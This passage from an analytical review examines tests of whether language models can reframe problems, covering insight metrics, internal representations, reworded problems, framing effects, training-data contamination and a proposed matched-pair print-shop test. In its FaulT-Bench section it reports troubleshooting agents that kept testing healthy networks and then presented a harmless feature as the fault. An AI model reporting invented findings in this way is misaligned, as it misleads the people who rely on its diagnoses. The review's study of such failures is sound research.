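The study also sets a stricter standard for an "Aha!" moment. It compares versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. For a given problem, all earlier versions must nearly always have failed and rarely have shifted. In the current version, solutions with a shift must beat the average:

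P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ

where δ is a threshold chosen by the researchers. Only 1.79% of samples qualified. This standard detects an ability that appears during training, and it would exclude a model that had always been good at changing its approach.

Larger models showed the same pattern in mathematics. GPT-4o was correct in 33.8% of solutions with a shift and 65.8% of those without. The evidence on DeepSeek-R1 is hard to use because the paper gives the model's shift rate as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

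Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than waiting for them to do it unprompted. After a first attempt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the model again with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. This raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, correcting about two wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point in crosswords and hardly at all in Rush Hour.

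The benefit was greatest when the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured its uncertainty at each step by the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as its next piece of text. H is zero when the model is sure of what comes next and high when it rates many continuations as about equally likely. The fifth of attempts with the highest average entropy gained most from the added line.

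This could help decide when a model should try again, and it resembles Aenugu's suggestion that solvers should look for a new representation when progress slows. However, the experiment does not show that the second attempt used a new representation, because a model that merely checked its arithmetic would also improve. The experiment used several wordings of the added line, but all of them asked for reconsideration.

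### Looking inside a model

A model's representation could also change without any sign in its writing. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks one at a time, and a disguised version that keeps the rules but replaces the names of the moves with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The model solved 96% of the plain puzzles and about a third of the disguised ones.

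The researchers used 15 disguises. At intervals during the model's reasoning, they recorded the list of numbers the model used to represent each move. At first, this representation depended heavily on the word that stood for the move. After roughly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model's representations of the same move were much more similar across disguises.

To test whether this change helped, they took representations from late in successful solutions and inserted them into the model's activity near the start of its work on other puzzles. Accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. Representations averaged over all the disguises also helped, which suggests that the representations encoded what a move does and not only the word for it.

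This is much better evidence of a change of representation than the word "wait", because the researchers altered the representation itself and saw the effect on accuracy. But the change is modest, since the puzzle still has the same blocks, moves and goal, and the model has learned what some misleading words mean. To reframe the problem as in the chessboard puzzle, the model would have to describe the blocks by a property that isn't in the rules. The model that QwQ-32B was built from showed a similar change when it read the same reasoning, so the ability does not seem to depend on training in reasoning. QwQ-32B may simply write enough for the change to take effect.

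### Solving a problem that someone else has reworded

Researchers can also supply the new representation themselves. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. A language model rewrote each problem in three ways without seeing the answer. One version broke the problem into smaller goals, another recast it as a different type of task (for example, checking something instead of building it), and the third removed the story and stated only the relations. The rewrites had to preserve the problem's meaning, constraints and set of correct answers, so they could change its representation but not its objective.

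Eight models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the older Llama 3.1 models, then attempted every version. Their accuracy on the original wording ranged from 42.5% to 63.6%. Counting a problem as solved if the model got any version right raised the range to 80.0% to 86.4%.

The higher figures are an upper limit, because the researchers used the answers to choose the wording. For each problem, the score was

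max(score on the original, scores on all the rewordings)

with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and receives each question in seven wordings. The chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99%, though the model knows nothing. Someone facing a new problem gets seven answers and no key to say which is right.

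Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from this effect in one model, GPT-4o-mini.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 43.7% |
| The original, six times | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and a fixed set of the three kinds of rewording | 76.0% |

Extra attempts and casual rewording account for about half of the 32-point rise. The rest suggests that the three kinds of rewording help on some problems, though the benefit depended on how well the rewording suited the problem. Stating the bare relations helped most with questions that asked for an explanation, while recasting the task reduced accuracy by about 24 percentage points on questions that asked the model to find or classify something.

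Choosing a wording without seeing the answers achieved only a small part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues worked out which rewording suited each type of problem and gave these recommendations to GPT-4o, which reworded 18.7% of 1,064 new problems. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.0 percentage points on the reworded problems, but by only 2.0 points on the whole set. Much of the improvement came from the older Llama models. On the reworded problems, the smaller Llama model gained 31.2 points and GPT-5-mini gained 2.0.

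GPT-4o also chose rewordings without the recommendations, which was the study's closest test of whether a model can find a reformulation for itself. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the problems it chose to reword. A language model could produce useful rewordings on request, but it was bad at judging which one a problem needed.

Some of the successful rewordings also made it clearer what would pass the test, which is simpler than changing the representation. For example, one programming task was to write code that adds an item to a list. GPT-4o-mini wrote code that altered the existing list, which failed the test. When the task was reworded as a question about what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list, which passed.

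This study gave the models problems that had already been reworded, which is like giving someone a hint to colour the chessboard's squares. It therefore tested whether the models could solve a reworded problem, not whether they could find the rewording themselves.

### Rejecting a false problem statement

Another group of tests gives the model an incorrect problem statement. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 troubleshooting tasks on simulated computer networks. Each begins with a ticket, a message from someone reporting a fault. In 80 tasks the ticket is accurate. In 48 there is a real fault, but the ticket names the wrong device or cause. In the remaining 72 the network has no fault.

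Each of three agents investigated every task three times, with 22 diagnostic tools and up to 20 turns. Two of them, Claude Code and a specialised troubleshooting agent called SADE, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The third used GPT-5 in a plain loop of reasoning and action. A language model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1, mostly for correctness and partly for the explanation.

The agents averaged 0.932 on accurate tickets. They did about as well when the ticket blamed the wrong device (0.957) or the wrong cause (0.911), because the real fault left evidence they could find. On healthy networks the average fell to 0.820. SADE invented a fault in 24% of the runs in which it gave an answer, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. Their records show that they usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept testing until they found a harmless feature of the network and presented it as the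 cause.

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote the false tickets while leaving the networks unchanged.

| False ticket | Average score | Answers that invented a fault | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, sure of the cause | 0.820 | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 0.638 | 35% | 19% |
| The same, without addresses or device names | 0.497 | 47% | 22% |

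Confident false claims did little harm because the agent could test and disprove them, but vague complaints contained nothing definite to disprove. With the vaguest tickets, Claude Code went from the lowest rate of invented faults to the highest, at 74% of the runs it answered, and it ran out of turns in about half of all runs.

Rejecting a false ticket resembles reframing in one respect, because the agent has to go back from looking for the cause of a fault to checking whether there is one. But the answer form already included a question about whether anything was wrong, so "no fault" was a permitted answer. The agent only had to accept the results of its own tests, not devise a new formulation of the problem. Similarly, a landlord who times the lift and finds it quite fast has corrected a false premise but has not yet thought of the mirrors.

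*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a question changes a model's answer when the facts stay the same. The researchers wrote questions about 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and household robotics. In one, a customer wants to sue a chain whose local shop has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classed this as a question about courts. A leading question might instead be "Is this a consumer question?"

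Nine openly available models answered the questions in law, medicine and finance. On multiple-choice questions, they were right 55% to 62% of the time when the wording was neutral, 70% to 90% when it favoured the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, no model answered every version correctly for even one situation.

That last result exaggerates the models' weakness, because each situation had about 63 yes-or-no versions on average. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right for only about half of the situations. The models still did poorly, with an average accuracy on these questions of only 52% to 61%, not far above guessing. Kim and colleagues also required an immediate answer with no written reasoning and did not test commercial models on these questions, so the results may not apply to current reasoning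 models.

To score well here, a model must give the same answer however the question describes the facts. This ability is valuable, but it is almost the reverse of reframing, in which a new description leads to a different solution. A model could give perfectly consistent answers without ever producing a description of its own.

### What can go wrong with these tests

A model may have seen a puzzle and its solution in training. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave insight problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked them whether they had seen the problems before. Their answers were unrelated to their success, but a language model has no reliable record of what it was trained on. The riddles in Mizumoto and colleagues' study were on a public website, although each answer was on a separate page. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that models relying on memory would have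 scored much higher. That argument is reasonable for the models that did badly, but GPT-5's good score could reflect either greater ability or greater exposure to the riddles. The researchers now keep 159 of the riddles private and plan to add new ones.

Disguising a puzzle does not always stop a model from recognising it. QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld even when the disguise used random strings of letters, which should have been the hardest to connect with blocks. It translated the strings back into ordinary moves and needed about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that some version of the disguised puzzle was probably in the model's training data.

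A correct answer may also come from persistence alone. A person can find that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 total 5,050 by adding them one at a time, or by noticing that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 478 difficult brainteasers, many of which have both a short, clever solution and a long, mechanical one. OpenAI's o3 solved about 80% of the mathematical puzzles and 68% of the logical ones. Han and colleagues found that models often produced the clever solution but sometimes used brute force when a clever one was available. A prompt that discouraged brute force left o3's accuracy on the mathematical puzzles unchanged, but accuracy alone cannot show whether its methods changed.

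Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what a model computed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their method can miss a change the model did not put into words, and can count mere hesitation as a change. Mizumoto and colleagues defend a limited use of written reasoning. They argue that a model that writes down the right answer and then gives a wrong one has failed to endorse a correct candidate, even if the writing does not reflect its real reasoning. This argument supports their finding about dropped answers, but it does not show how the model reached the candidate.

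Many of the models in these studies were also small or old. The main evidence on shifts during reasoning comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the mental-set study used models from 2024. In *CresOWLve* (2026), a test of creative problem solving that draws on real-world knowledge, scores ranged from below 10% to above 80%, depending on the model and the measure. No model without extended reasoning reached 30%. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence about what language models in general can do.

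### A better test

A better test would use matched pairs of tasks, like the two folders of road data in the transport example. Both tasks in a pair would have the same objective, but changing the formulation would allow the solver to reach a much better solution in only one of them. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A print shop has 12 orders, each for five leaflets in five different inks. Printing a leaflet takes 5 minutes and changing the ink takes 20. The objective is to minimise the total time on the press. The solver receives a planning program that can arrange the orders, and the leaflets within each order, in any sequence. The solver can also submit its own list of leaflets, and no rule requires the leaflets in an order to be printed together.

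In version A, all 12 orders use the same five inks. The planning program can start each order with the ink that finished the last one, but every order still needs four ink changes. The best plan therefore takes

48 × 20 + 60 × 5 = 1,260 minutes.

A solver that schedules leaflets instead of orders can print everything in one ink before changing to the next. This schedule needs four ink changes and takes 380 minutes. The planning program will never produce it, however long it searches, because the program cannot represent this schedule.

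In version B, each order shares one ink with the next, and all the other inks are different, so there are 49 inks. The best sequence of orders again needs 48 changes and takes 1,260 minutes. Scheduling the leaflets separately cannot improve on this, because 49 inks need at least 48 changes.

Suppose two models and a group of people attempt each version 100 times, with a new person or a fresh session every time. The table shows how many attempts split up the orders.

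| Solver | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Model Y | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| People | 55 | 8 | 47 |

Model X would have the better average time in version A, at 644 minutes to Model Y's 732, if every attempt that didn't split up the orders found the best sequence for them. But X splits up the orders almost as often when this gains nothing. Although this habit is useful in a print shop, it doesn't show that X identified the orders as the obstacle. Model Y and the people mostly split up the orders when the inks repeat.

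The schedule itself shows whether a solver split up the orders, so this part of the test does not depend on written reasoning. Human graders would still have to look for solvers that described the better schedule but failed to submit it, as the riddle results suggest some will. The graders should not know which version a solver received, since they may read more insight into a record if they know a better solution existed. The researchers would also have to remove the inks and the times from the records, because either would reveal the version.

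Model Y could attempt version A again with the sentence "Leaflets from different orders can be printed together" added. If it then reached 380 minutes in 98 of 100 attempts, most of its 40 failures without the sentence would have come from not finding the formulation rather than from being unable to use it. Zhang and colleagues' study measures only how much supplied rewordings help, so it can't separate these two kinds of failure.

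Human participants need the same instructions, planning program and opportunity to practise as the models. The researchers should publish the full spread of human results, not just the average, because an average of 50% can mean that everyone solves half the tasks or half the people solve them all.

One print shop would not be enough, because grouping jobs to avoid changeovers is a standard idea in manufacturing and a model may just recall it. The test would need many pairs with unrelated hidden structures, including some that the researchers devised after the model's training and kept private. It would also need a limit on computing wherever a long enough search in the original formulation could reach the better solution. Aenugu points out that a problem can be solvable in principle with a solver's present concepts but still out of reach in practice. Without a limit, a fast computer may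 reach the solution without a better description of the problem.

Even then, the test would cover only changes of representation. A solver that asked whether the customers need all 60 leaflets would get no credit for asking.
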